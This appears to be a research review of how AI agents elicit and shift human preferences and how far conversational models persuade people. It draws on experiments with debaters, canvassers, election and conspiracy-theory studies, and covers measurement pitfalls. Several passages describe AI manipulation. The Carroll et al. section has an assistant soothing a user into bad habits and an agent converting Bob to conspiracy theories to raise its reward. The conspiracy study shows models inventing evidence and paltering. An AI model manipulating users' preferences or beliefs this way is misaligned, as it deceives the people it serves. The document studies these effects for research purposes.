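Li and colleagues checked whether GPT-4's questions had changed people's preferences. They compared test-case answers from people it had questioned with answers from people who had written a paragraph instead, and saw no shift. This is evidence against a large shift in one direction, but the groups were small, and changes in opposite directions would have cancelled out. The people who wrote a paragraph had also spent time thinking about their preferences, so the comparison can't show whether thinking about them changed them.

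*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) did find a shift, although its agents were not trying to learn anything. In the study, 200 American adults gave advice on other people's dilemmas. Three quarters of them first talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which were instructed to help them think without recommending anything. The rest read a fixed text written by AI. On a questionnaire straight afterwards, those who had talked to a model gave personal interests more weight relative to social ones than the readers did, by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. The difference had almost vanished by the next task.

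The conversations also took about four minutes longer than the reading, which may explain part of the effect. Even so, an agent that asked about someone's values right after such a conversation might record a passing mood as a lasting priority.

### What a leading question costs

A question can subtly lead a person by assuming something they haven't said. In a sample exchange from Guven and colleagues, someone says they think they were about 20 when they first thought about the green transition. The interviewer then asks what specific event or experience at that age prompted it. There may have been no such event, but it is easier to come up with one than to correct the interviewer.

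Suppose half the users of an app want a daily reminder, and an agent asks, "You'd like a daily reminder, wouldn't you?" Everyone who wants one says yes, but so do 20% of those who don't. The probability that someone who says yes really wants the reminder is

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.83$$

An agent that ignores its own influence will treat every yes as proof that the user wants reminders. Of 1,000 users, 600 will say yes, and 100 of them will get reminders they don't want. The agent will also overestimate how much information it gains, counting 1 bit per user when the average is 0.61.

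The error can last because once an agent gives a possibility zero probability, nothing the person says later can raise it. Choudhury and colleagues reduce this risk by discarding a possibility only when it makes an earlier answer sufficiently unlikely. But that helps only if the model accounts for people's tendency to give in to leading questions.

The developer could estimate the effect by asking half the users a neutral question. If 50% say yes to the neutral question and 60% to the leading one, the leading question has changed the answers of a fifth of those who would otherwise have said no. This corrects the total but doesn't identify which users were affected. Some of them may have had no view about reminders until they said yes, and may now feel that they want one.

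### Is the preference the person's own?

The simplest check is to ask the same question again later. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. They analysed answers from 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six cases came up twice in every session. On average, people changed their answer to the same case between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often when the case was difficult.

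A changed answer could mean that the person was tired or had reconsidered. Keswani and colleagues found that some people took fewer facts about the patients into account as the sessions went on, while others seemed to vary at random. A steady answer is also ambiguous, because a chatbot's influence can last. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a persuasive chatbot's effect on moral judgments was still present after 14 days. Asking again would have caught the temporary shift that Rahman and colleagues found, but this lasting shift would have looked like a firm conviction.

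An agent can also ask the question again with the wording reversed. Someone who agrees that they would like a reminder and then agrees that they would rather do without one probably has no settled view. The second question should come some time after the first, because people may remember their answer and try to be consistent. This test can't detect an influence that affects both answers equally. If an agent has shown someone only expensive boots, they may express the same view about price under either wording. The casino gamblers might have passed too, since their answers depended on whether they were choosing between bets or pricing them.

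Later choices show whether people act on what they said. One of Li and colleagues' participants wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", and then accepted one ending in ".edu". The choice corrected a rule that the person had stated too narrowly. But choices are not neutral either, because people choose among the options they see, and an agent that has guessed wrong may show only options that fit its guess. Simon et al. (2008) also found that people construct preferences to serve the decision at hand, and that these preferences do not constrain later decisions. A different choice later is therefore weak evidence that the first preference was false.

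The person may also have changed their mind in the meantime, and models are bad at tracking such changes. *HorizonBench* (2026) tests them on long generated histories in which a user's preferences change. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave the current preference 28.5% of the time and the outdated one 29.5% of the time. Google's Gemini 4 Argon gave the current preference 63.5% of the time and the outdated one 19.5%. Even with a much shorter history in which the user stated the change outright, GPT-6 Astra gave the outdated preference in about a quarter of its answers.

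Finally, researchers can tell people how an agent influenced them and ask whether they stand by the result. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI, looked for similar reactions to try to distinguish distorted values from genuine moral development. Signs of distortion included users later saying the AI had talked them into a position, or adopting its moral framing and then rejecting it. The study counted regret only if users connected it to the AI.

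That rule avoids blaming the AI for every regret, but it misses influence that people never notice. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, people's opinions of the model did not significantly predict how much their values had shifted. Checking whether people endorse a change also can't reveal whether an agent has altered the values they use when they reflect.

### Satisfying people by changing what they want

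So far the agent has changed preferences by accident, but it could also have an incentive to change them. An agent rewarded for satisfying users can earn that reward by meeting their existing preferences or by shifting those preferences toward what it can provide. Even rewarding an agent for predicting people correctly creates this problem, because its score also rises if its questions make people more predictable.

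Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, illustrate the problem with an example in which Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. Training rewards the assistant for her future satisfaction, and the assistant learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than nagging does. She ends up eating badly and feeling content, an outcome that would have horrified her when she first asked for help.

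To analyse such cases, the researchers extend the Markov decision process so that the person's state of mind, $\theta$, can change along with the conversation. An action $a_t$ now affects both the next situation $s_{t+1}$ and the next state of mind $\theta_{t+1}$. If the agent tries to please people as they are at each moment, it maximises

$$\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

where $R_{\theta_t}$ is the value that the person puts on the action at that moment. In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first he hates this, and the reward is −100. But the theories turn him into a believer, and from then on each one earns 100. After two steps the total is zero, and from the third step on it is positive. An agent that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert him.

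Making the agent plan less far ahead would save Bob, but it doesn't always help. Clickbait pleases people immediately but loses the agent their trust later, so only an agent that plans further ahead has a reason to avoid it. Carroll and colleagues therefore compared eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose judgement counts.

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The agent gains by making people easier to please |
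| The person at the end | Any influence pays if the person ends up approving |
| The person at the start | The agent holds people to preferences they might outgrow |
| The person as they would have become without the agent | The agent can't help people improve on that, and some bad influence still pays |
| The person at each moment, if the agent leaves the course of their preferences unchanged | There may be almost nothing the agent can do |
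| The person at each moment, with no thought for the future | Quick tricks such as clickbait still pay |
| One version of the person that the designer picks | The designer has to know which version is right |
| Every version, each of which must be at least as well off as without the agent | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

Relying on the preferences a person has at the start can fail, even though it may seem the safest choice. Suppose Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life once he had it. An agent that followed his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, unhappy. The researchers liken standard post-training, in which people rate answers after reading them, to relying on the preferences a person has at the end. The similarity could help explain why models flatter their users.

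The examples are deliberately simple, and they assume the agent knows what people want and how those wants will change. Carroll and colleagues reply that the problem remains even with such perfect knowledge. They also assume one can say how a person would have developed without the agent, which is hard to establish for someone who uses it every day. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people often help each other acceptably without a theory of which self to serve.

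Kanwal and Tran reply that influence is unavoidable and not bad in itself, so an objective that usually recommends doing nothing is of little use. They would let agents pursue people's well-being within limits. One limit is reflective endorsement:

$$D_{\text{refl}}(\tau; \theta_T) \le \varepsilon$$

Here $\tau$ is everything that happened, $\theta_T$ is the person's state of mind at the end, and $D_{\text{refl}}$ measures how strongly that person would reject what happened. $\varepsilon$ is the most dissatisfaction the designer will allow. This limit alone would permit what happened to Alice, because she approves at the end, so the proposal also needs its separate limit on how far an agent may shift people's preferences and beliefs. Kanwal and Tran do not say how to measure either the dissatisfaction or the shift in practice.

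*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that preferences should not be treated as basic. If that is right, comparing Bob's preferences before and after leaves out what matters most, such as whether the conspiracy theories are true. Keeping preferences fixed isn't neutral either. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that widely used systems with fixed targets could tie people to values their society is leaving behind.

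### What people give away by answering

Good questions are designed to draw out a lot of information. Twenty yes-or-no answers that each provide 1 bit can single out one possibility from about a million. Li and colleagues warn that even a little information can be enough to predict other personal characteristics. Someone who explains which articles they like may reveal their religion or an illness without mentioning either.

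People's answers can also be used against them. A customer who tells a shopping agent the most they would pay weakens their bargaining position if the agent works for the shop, and a persuader can use personal details to tailor its arguments.

Guven and colleagues ran their interviewer on their own computers, partly to keep the students' answers from an outside company, though this did not protect the answers from the researchers. Students could also press a button to skip a question, which they did 22 times, always with the AI interviewer.

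## How far can one conversation move an opinion, and what moves it?

In recent experiments, one typed conversation with a language model instructed to persuade has usually moved opinions on a policy by about 9 to 14 points on a 100-point scale. Someone who started at 40, mildly opposed, would end up at about 50. Skilled human persuaders using the same chat window move opinions a little over half as far as the best models do.

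### AI against expert persuaders

The most thorough comparison of AI with human persuaders comes from Hackenburg and colleagues, who ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with one of ten positions on British policy, chatted about it, typically for 14 minutes, without being told whether their partner was human, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral subject.

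The AI's human competitors included ordinary online workers, the winners of a four-round persuasion tournament, and world championship debaters. The debaters could choose their issues, research them in advance and win bonuses of £1,000, and each held about five practice conversations. Over the first two experiments, the AI moved people 13.9 points further than the neutral chat did. The debaters moved people 6.0 points less than the AI did.

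In the second experiment, debaters could use a coaching tool to practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their past results and see what the AI would have written at key moments. They still fell 4.1 points short of the AI.

The AI wrote 294 words per message and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. The researchers therefore gave some people an AI slowed to the debaters' pace and limited to their message length. Because models don't keep to word limits very well, the researchers adjusted the target every day to correct for earlier messages. For example, if a model had averaged 60 words over the first half of its conversations and the goal was 51, its target for the second half would be 42. With both limits in place, the AI was 4.2 points less persuasive, which put it level with the coached debaters.

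Debaters train to impress judges, so the third experiment used 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations each. They earned £140 an hour and saw the issues a week in advance. They moved people's opinions by 6.9 points, and the AI moved opinions 5.9 points more than the canvassers did.

In the fourth experiment, the donation test, the AI raised about three times as much as the canvassers. The canvassers should have had an advantage, since their firm had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The share of people who gave something was 6 percentage points higher with the AI, and its donors gave 13 pence more of their £1 on average. The AI had instructions to explain what a donation achieves in practice. People also found it more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers, though those it persuaded may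 have rated it more highly for that reason.

Some of the rules favoured the AI. The human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared text or type while they waited for a reply. They were also strangers to the people they were persuading, and a friend or a family doctor might do better. All the conversations were in writing, so the result doesn't extend to door-to-door canvassing.

### Elections and campaign advertisements

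*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with campaign videos of 30 to 60 seconds, because political campaigns mostly reach people through advertisements. Its two experiments had 19,145 participants and tested seven models. On whether illegal immigrants should qualify for cheaper in-state college tuition, a video raised support by 13.5 percentage points and a chatbot by 20.3. On the minimum wage, chatbots shifted opinion by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for a video. The minimum wage video failed to load, so the researchers took that estimate from an earlier study and adjusted it to match the new participants.

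These figures are shares of people, not points on the 100-point scale above. A typical conversation had seven turns and more than 600 words from the chatbot, and a longer video might have narrowed the gap.

In the second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted opinion most, by an average of 18.7 points across both issues, followed by GPT-5 (15.6), Gemini 3 (14.7) and Grok 4 (11.8). The order was the same on each issue. The averages are imprecise, but on the minimum wage alone Claude led Grok by 6 points, about three times the standard error of that difference.

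Lin and colleagues' election experiments, published in *Nature* in 2025, covered contests in the United States, Canada and Poland. The researchers randomly chose which side the chatbot argued for, to avoid favouring one candidate. Scientific American reported larger effects among about 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles than among Americans. The largest shift was among 500 people in Massachusetts who discussed a ballot measure to legalise psychedelics. That question divided voters less along party lines, as PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* noted, and many of them had probably not made up their minds.

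Conspiracy theories are a common subject of this research. Velez and colleagues cite a pooled estimate that AI dialogues reduced belief in them by an average of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials. That is somewhat more than the 0.36 from the open conversation about basic income in their own experiment.

### Why older studies found a tie

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies that directly compared how persuasive AI and people are, with 17,422 participants and 12 separate comparisons. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations, which is effectively zero.

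In seven of those 12 comparisons, people read a single message, usually of under 200 words, so the AI had no chance to hold a conversation. Stanford University (2025), summarizing its own researchers' work on such messages, likewise described AI and human authors as about equally persuasive. A short text removes the advantages in speed and length that the AI had over the debaters, and it gives a human author time to think. The models were also old, with five comparisons using GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 and four using GPT-4.

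One political study supplied almost half of the participants. It did use conversations, with one of Anthropic's Claude 3 models, and found no significant difference between chatbot and human persuasion. Chen, Kalla and Le, who had all worked on that study, repeated the comparison with newer models and found that the chatbots were more persuasive.

The results behind the average of 0.02 also varied a lot. Hölbling and colleagues estimated that about three quarters of the spread reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. The model, the format and the subject together seemed to account for most of the variation, but this finding is tentative because it rests on only 12 comparisons. None of the three had a statistically significant effect when the researchers tested it alone.

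### Changing one thing at a time

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) is the largest attempt to find out why AI persuades. In its three experiments, 76,977 British participants talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers varied the model, its training, its instructions and the information it had about the person, and compared people's opinions after the conversation with those of a control group.

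In the levers study, reading a 200-word message by GPT-4.5 moved people by 6.9 points, and talking to GPT-4.5 moved them by 3.6 points more than the message did. Argyle et al. (2025) had found little benefit from interaction over a single generic message, but the levers study was much larger and could reliably measure a difference of this size.

| What the researchers changed or compared | Extra effect (points) | Effect without it (points) |
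|---|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 | 8.6 |
| Choosing the reply with the best predicted effect, open models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Ten times as much computation in training | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| Choosing the reply with the best predicted effect, commercial models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 | 8.5 |
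| Copying the most persuasive earlier dialogues | 0.3 | 7.3 |

The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would change the person's mind. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This kind of post-training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%. It made Llama-3.1-8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Commercial models gained less, possibly because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter much.

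Copying 9,000 of the most persuasive dialogues from the first experiment had no measurable effect. This fits the earlier finding that an agent can learn what successful persuaders say without learning when to say it.

Larger models were only modestly more persuasive. The two versions of GPT-4o were presumably the same size and differed in how OpenAI trained them after pretraining. The difference in persuasiveness between them was twice the gain expected from ten times as much computation. The newer GPT-4o was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which were probably much larger.

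Giving the models personal information about people made them little more persuasive. The researchers told the models what people thought about the issue and why, and in some conditions added nine facts such as their age and party. No version increased the effect by more than 1 point. Argyle et al. likewise found that tailored messages did little better than a generic one. This may surprise readers who remember Cambridge Analytica, the firm that claimed to have swayed voters with messages tailored to their personalities. But people reveal a good deal about themselves in conversation anyway, so the result shows only that giving a chatbot information about them beforehand adds little. It may still matter whether the chatbot responds to what the person says.

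### Facts in bulk

The levers study also compared eight persuasion strategies. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points, while those told to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points, 27% more. Appealing to the person's moral values did worse than that first instruction alone, as did deep canvassing, a technique in which campaigners listen at length and exchange personal experiences.

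The number of checkable claims a model makes may partly explain how persuasive it is. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation when instructed to use facts, compared with fewer than 10 otherwise. Strategies that produced more claims also tended to persuade more, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points of opinion change. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all the study's conditions.

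Hackenburg and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared AI with experts. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average effect. Averages over hundreds of conversations hide most of the differences between individuals, so claim counts are unlikely to predict a particular person's change of mind this well.

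Additional claims probably have diminishing returns. The AI at full speed made 25 more claims than the slowed one but moved opinions only 4.2 points further, less than the 7.5 points expected if each extra claim had added 0.3.

When the researchers accounted for the number of claims, the remaining difference between AI and human persuaders was small enough to be due to chance. Human persuaders who made more claims also did better. Human persuaders who said they had relied on stories, shared values or open questions did no better than those who had relied on facts.

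Lin and colleagues tested the role of facts more directly by forbidding some of their chatbots to use facts and evidence. PsyPost reports that these chatbots' effect on opinions dropped by more than half. But Chen and colleagues object that such a ban may make a model worse at conversation in general.

### More persuasive, less accurate

Models that produce many claims get a larger share of them wrong. In the levers study, a program that professional fact-checkers had validated rated 81% of 466,769 claims as accurate. For the newer version of GPT-4o, the share was 62% when it was told to use facts and 78% under other instructions. The same instruction lowered GPT-4.5's accuracy from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. Choosing replies by their predicted persuasive effect also lowered accuracy, by about 2 percentage points in the open models.

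Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that an AI combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would move people's opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among those who disagreed at the start. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

The false claims could be partly responsible for the persuasion, or they could be a by-product of making so many claims. David Rand, a psychologist who worked on both this study and the election experiments, leans towards the second explanation. According to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), he suspects that a chatbot pushed to supply more and more facts runs out of true ones and starts inventing them.

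In one test, the researchers told a model to use fabricated information, and it became no more persuasive. But its share of false claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, too little to show what a thoroughly dishonest model could do. Across all conditions, once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims, more false claims were not associated with a larger effect.

Rand told Scientific American that in the election experiments, models arguing for right-leaning candidates made many more inaccurate claims, across countries and models.

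### Does truth have an advantage?

If people can recognise a good argument, it should be easier for an AI to talk them out of a false belief than into one. Early results were encouraging. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, had GPT-4 Turbo talk to 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory. The model responded to each person's own reasons with evidence, and belief fell by about 20%. But every conversation argued against the theory, so the experiment couldn't show how well the same method would persuade people to believe one.

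In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could raise or lower people's belief in conspiracy theories. Each of 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked with a model randomly assigned to argue for or against it. In most of the experiments, the model was allowed to lie. Fact-checking rated about nine in ten of the theories as false.

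| Model | Belief after arguing for the theory | Belief after arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o with instructions to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

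Without an instruction to be accurate, GPT-4o was about as good at spreading conspiracy theories as at refuting them, and OpenAI's safeguards made no significant difference. In the chemtrails example from Costello and colleagues, one person's belief rose from 49 to 99 on a scale from 0 to 100 after standard GPT-4o supplied invented evidence that the government sprays chemicals to control behaviour.

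The fall of 12.1 points with the unprotected GPT-4o equals 1.06 standard deviations, more than twice the average of 0.45 across the nine pooled trials. The standard deviation was therefore only 11.4 points (12.1 ÷ 1.06), because everyone in the study started out unsure and so gave similar ratings. Among people with a wider range of views, the same change in points would be a much smaller effect in standard deviations.

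Arguing for the truth did produce the largest shifts more often. With the unprotected GPT-4o, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Average belief started at about 55, which left slightly more room to fall than to rise, but that probably doesn't explain a difference of this size.

Instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments made it about two thirds less effective at promoting the theories but left it roughly as good at refuting them. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't, often because it began listing true facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When it did promote the theory, it still had 64% of the standard model's effect.

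It did this mostly with true statements. A model can stress the suggestive facts about an event, leave out the context that explains them, and let the person draw the wrong conclusion. Psychologists call this paltering. Even in the most accurate quarter of standard GPT-4o's conversations, belief in the theories rose by 11.5 points. Fact-checking such a conversation claim by claim may turn up almost nothing to correct.

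Persuading someone of a falsehood may not take many outright lies. Among the newer models, the share of claims that were false was less than half as large for Claude as for Gemini or Grok, yet Claude raised belief in the theories at least as much. The models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

GPT-5.2 is missing from the table because it mostly refused to follow its instructions. It argued against the theory in 62.5% of the conversations where it was told to promote it, and belief fell by 14.0 points. Only 3.6% of its claims were false. A developer can evidently build a capable model that resists such instructions, although three of the four newer models in the experiment usually complied.

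After the unprotected GPT-4o had promoted a theory, participants had a second conversation in which they learned that it had misled them and saw its false claims rebutted. This correction lowered belief in the theory by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. Corrections may work less well for the public, because this one came immediately and from a source that knew exactly which false claims the person had just heard.

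People were also more careful about what they would pass on. In the experiment with the newer models, they wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation. Among those who heard the case against it, the share who would post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. Claude and Grok both raised private belief by more than 20 points, but they raised the share of people willing to post in favour by less than 9, which could be due to chance. People may hesitate to share something that could embarrass them even when they partly believe it.

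### Do people argue less with an AI?

People may also behave differently simply because they think they are talking to a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some were told that their partner was an AI and others that it was a person, but in both cases a language model wrote the replies and argued for the opposite of the participant's view. Participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

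Tomaino traces this to a belief that arguing with AI is pointless. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than a person, and many thought it had either no real opinions or fixed ones. People who therefore didn't defend their own position became more open to the other one.

FBK Magazine reports that in an earlier debating experiment with GPT-4, people who believed their opponent was an AI also agreed with it more, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the belief or the agreement came first. In Tomaino's experiments, people were told who their partner was, so the belief came first.

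Other evidence weighs against the idea that AI persuades people because they know it is AI. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2025) found that people who knew or suspected that an AI was involved were more critical of its arguments. Rand and colleagues told some people that the chatbot was a human expert, and according to AIhub it still reduced their belief in conspiracy theories. Researchers who tested whether AI's identity makes it persuasive report little evidence for this in Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT change your mind?*

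The topic may explain part of the disagreement. Few people care much about when they exercise, so they can easily concede the point to a machine, but someone with a firm political opinion might want to defend it against anyone. Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more were easier to move in either direction, and frequent AI users were harder to move. Political views made no reliable difference.

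### Weighing the explanations

The best-supported explanation for how AI changes opinions is that it quickly supplies many relevant claims that sound factual. Telling models to use facts, forbidding them to use facts and slowing them down all changed how many claims they made or how much they relied on them, and persuasion changed as this explanation predicts. UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) describes a similar contrast on a small scale. GPT-4 wrote eight sentences for every two from a human persuader and gave practical help, such as naming vegan brands. The human persuaders were better at asking questions but less persuasive.

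A rival explanation is that AI sounds more certain. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) linked an AI's lead over paid persuaders partly to its use of emphatic words like "completely". In the contest with the experts, however, the AI won despite using fewer such words than its human opponents.

Studies disagree about whether factual instructions make a model more persuasive. Chen and colleagues used the same instructions as the levers study and found no overall benefit. With them, GPT-4.1's effect dropped from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points and GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. Claude and Grok did slightly better, but the differences could be due to chance. These models write a lot even without the instructions, so the instructions may have changed the kind of claims they made more than the number.

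Chen and colleagues also had a model rate 4,790 of the conversations for the chatbot's use of ten strategies. Citing named sources and numbers had no relation to how far people's opinions moved. Suggesting a concrete action, such as calling a state representative, was associated with the largest shifts, and challenging the person's position with the smallest. But a chatbot is more likely to suggest action to someone who already seems convinced and to argue with someone who resists, so the effect of people's reactions on the chatbot's choice of strategy may explain these associations.

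The comparison with the slowed AI doesn't isolate the effect of the number of claims either, because the slowed AI also wrote less and answered later, which gave people more time to think of objections. People also rated it 7.5 points more humanlike, which by Tomaino's account should make them argue back more. When Hackenburg and colleagues considered the number of words and claims together, claims predicted persuasion better, but a clean test would keep message length and speed fixed and vary only the number of claims.

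Getting people to act may depend on something other than what changes their opinions. In the earlier experiment on political action, facts about the issue were the least effective at getting people to sign petitions. The AI that raised so much money for Save the Children focused on what a donation would achieve.

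## How can a change of belief be measured?

Nobody can observe a belief directly, so researchers infer it from what people say and do. In most studies of persuasive AI, they ask participants the same question before and after a conversation, then compare those who talked to a persuasive agent with those who didn't.

### Asking before and after

In the levers study, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people to answer three questions about a political issue on a scale from 0 to 100 and to explain their view in writing. A program then randomly assigned each person either to a model that argued for one side or to a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Afterwards, everyone answered the three questions again.

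Suppose the average answer in such a study rises from 52 to 61 among people who talked to the agent (the treated group), and from 52 to 54 in the control group. The effect of the agent is

$$(61-52)-(54-52)=7 \text{ points}$$

If the standard deviation of people's answers is 25, this is 7/25, or 0.28 standard deviations.

Without the control group, a researcher would report 9 points, or 0.36 standard deviations, overstating the effect by nearly 30%. The control group's 2-point change could come from thinking about the subject again or from regression to the mean. Someone whose first answer was unusually low for them will probably give a higher one next time, even if their belief hasn't changed.

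Canadian data from Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, show how before-and-after changes can mislead. Supporters of Mark Carney rated how likely they were to vote, from 0 to 100, before and after talking to a chatbot that favoured him. Ratings rose by 5.4 points among those who started below 100 and fell by 1.2 among those who started at 100. These changes could appear even if the chatbot had no effect, because people at 100 cannot go up and people with a low first answer tend to drift up. Carney supporters who heard the case for Carney ended up rating their likelihood of voting only 0.45 points higher than those who heard the case for his rival, Pierre Poilievre, a difference that could easily be chance.

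The choice of control group also affects the result. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the control group chatted with an AI about a neutral subject such as recycling or artificial sweeteners, which cancels out any effect of spending several minutes with a chatbot. Most of the control group in the study by Chen and colleagues watched an unrelated video, which does not remove that effect. In the American election experiment, the main comparison was between two chatbots arguing for opposite candidates, so the difference between the groups combines the effects of both chatbots. The share of people who would vote for Kamala Harris was 3.1 percentage points higher with the pro-Harris chatbot than with the pro-Trump one, but the pro-Harris chatbot raised that share by 2.1 points from its starting level.

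If the groups are random, comparing their final answers is enough to estimate the effect. The first question makes the estimate more precise. With 500 people in each group and a standard deviation of 25, the standard error of the difference in final answers is

$$25\sqrt{\frac{1}{500}+\frac{1}{500}} \approx 1.6 \text{ points}$$

If people's first and second answers have a correlation of 0.9, adjusting for the first answer multiplies this error by $\sqrt{1-0.9^2}$, or 0.44, which reduces it to 0.7 points. A study without the first question would need about five times as many people to get an error this small.

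An attitude scale measures how far people moved, but not whether they moved closer to the truth. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment that could measure this, because it used economic questions on which academic economists agree. The experiment scored people from 0 to 4 before and after they talked to ChatGPT, with 0 meaning that they accepted the economists' view.

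### What an average hides

An average effect of 7 points could mean that everyone moved by 7 points, that one person in ten moved by 70 and nobody else moved, or that half the group rose by 20 and the other half fell by 6. The difference would matter a lot to a campaign that wants to avoid alienating its own supporters.

An experiment can't directly show the agent's effect on any one person, because researchers can't observe the same person both with and without the conversation. But they can compare how many people in each group changed their belief by a large amount, or estimate the effect separately for different kinds of people. In the levers study, conversations moved people by an average of 9.4 points overall and 15.2 points among those who disagreed at the start. People who already agree have less room to move, which researchers call a ceiling effect.

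The American election experiment had a severe ceiling effect because at least half of Trump's supporters had already rated their chance of voting at 100, the top of the scale. Among Trump supporters who started below 100, the pro-Trump chatbot raised the rated chance of voting by 4.0 points relative to the pro-Harris chatbot. Among those who started at 100, the difference between the two chatbots was 0.8 points.

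Average donations have a similar problem. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with professional fundraisers, they reported separately how many people gave and how much the donors gave. The number who gave is compared between random groups. The comparison of amounts is less reliable, because the AI and the fundraisers may have persuaded different kinds of people to become donors. If the AI persuaded some reluctant people who gave very little, they lowered its average, and its advantage in average donation among those who would have given anyway was larger than the reported 12.9 percentage points.

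Testing many subgroups and outcomes also produces false alarms. If 40 tests look for effects that don't exist, an average of two will pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. In the published peer reviews of the election study, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, a referee raised this problem after counting more than 40 statistical models without a correction. The final supplement reports q-values, which limit the expected share of false alarms among positive results.

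### Turning a scale into yes or no

Another referee pointed out that a voter who moves from 100 to 98 has conceded very little, and asked how many people had crossed the midpoint. Counting people on each side of a line makes sense because elections are decided by votes, but the apparent size of the effect then depends on where the line is.

Suppose the answers in the example follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25, around an average of 61 in the treated group and 54 in the control group. About 67% of treated people and 56% of controls are above 50, so a 7-point shift in the average appears as a difference of 11 percentage points. With a cutoff of 90 instead of 50, the shares are 12% and 7%, and the difference is only 5 percentage points. If everyone had started at either 20 or 80, a 7-point shift would move nobody across 50, and the measured effect at that cutoff would be zero.

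Chen and colleagues used a five-point scale, then counted any support as 1 and anything else as 0. A move from neutral to mild support therefore counts as a full change, but a move from strong to mild opposition doesn't count. This choice can change which model looks better. On the minimum wage, Grok 4 was the weakest of four models on the full scale, but with the 0-or-1 scoring it was slightly ahead of GPT-4.1, at 12.7 percentage points to 11.7.

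The measured change also depends on where people start. In Chen and colleagues' second experiment, people couldn't give a neutral answer at the start, and the chatbot always argued against the side they had chosen. Everyone therefore began by disagreeing with the position the chatbot argued for, which left the most room for people to switch sides. The levers study included people who already agreed with the model's position, so the two sets of results are hard to compare.

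### Guessing what the study wants

People who have just heard ten minutes of arguments for a policy can probably guess what the researchers hope to find, and some may adjust their answers to fit. Psychologists call this a demand effect. It is a particular concern in the election experiments because Nature Asia (2025) reports that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

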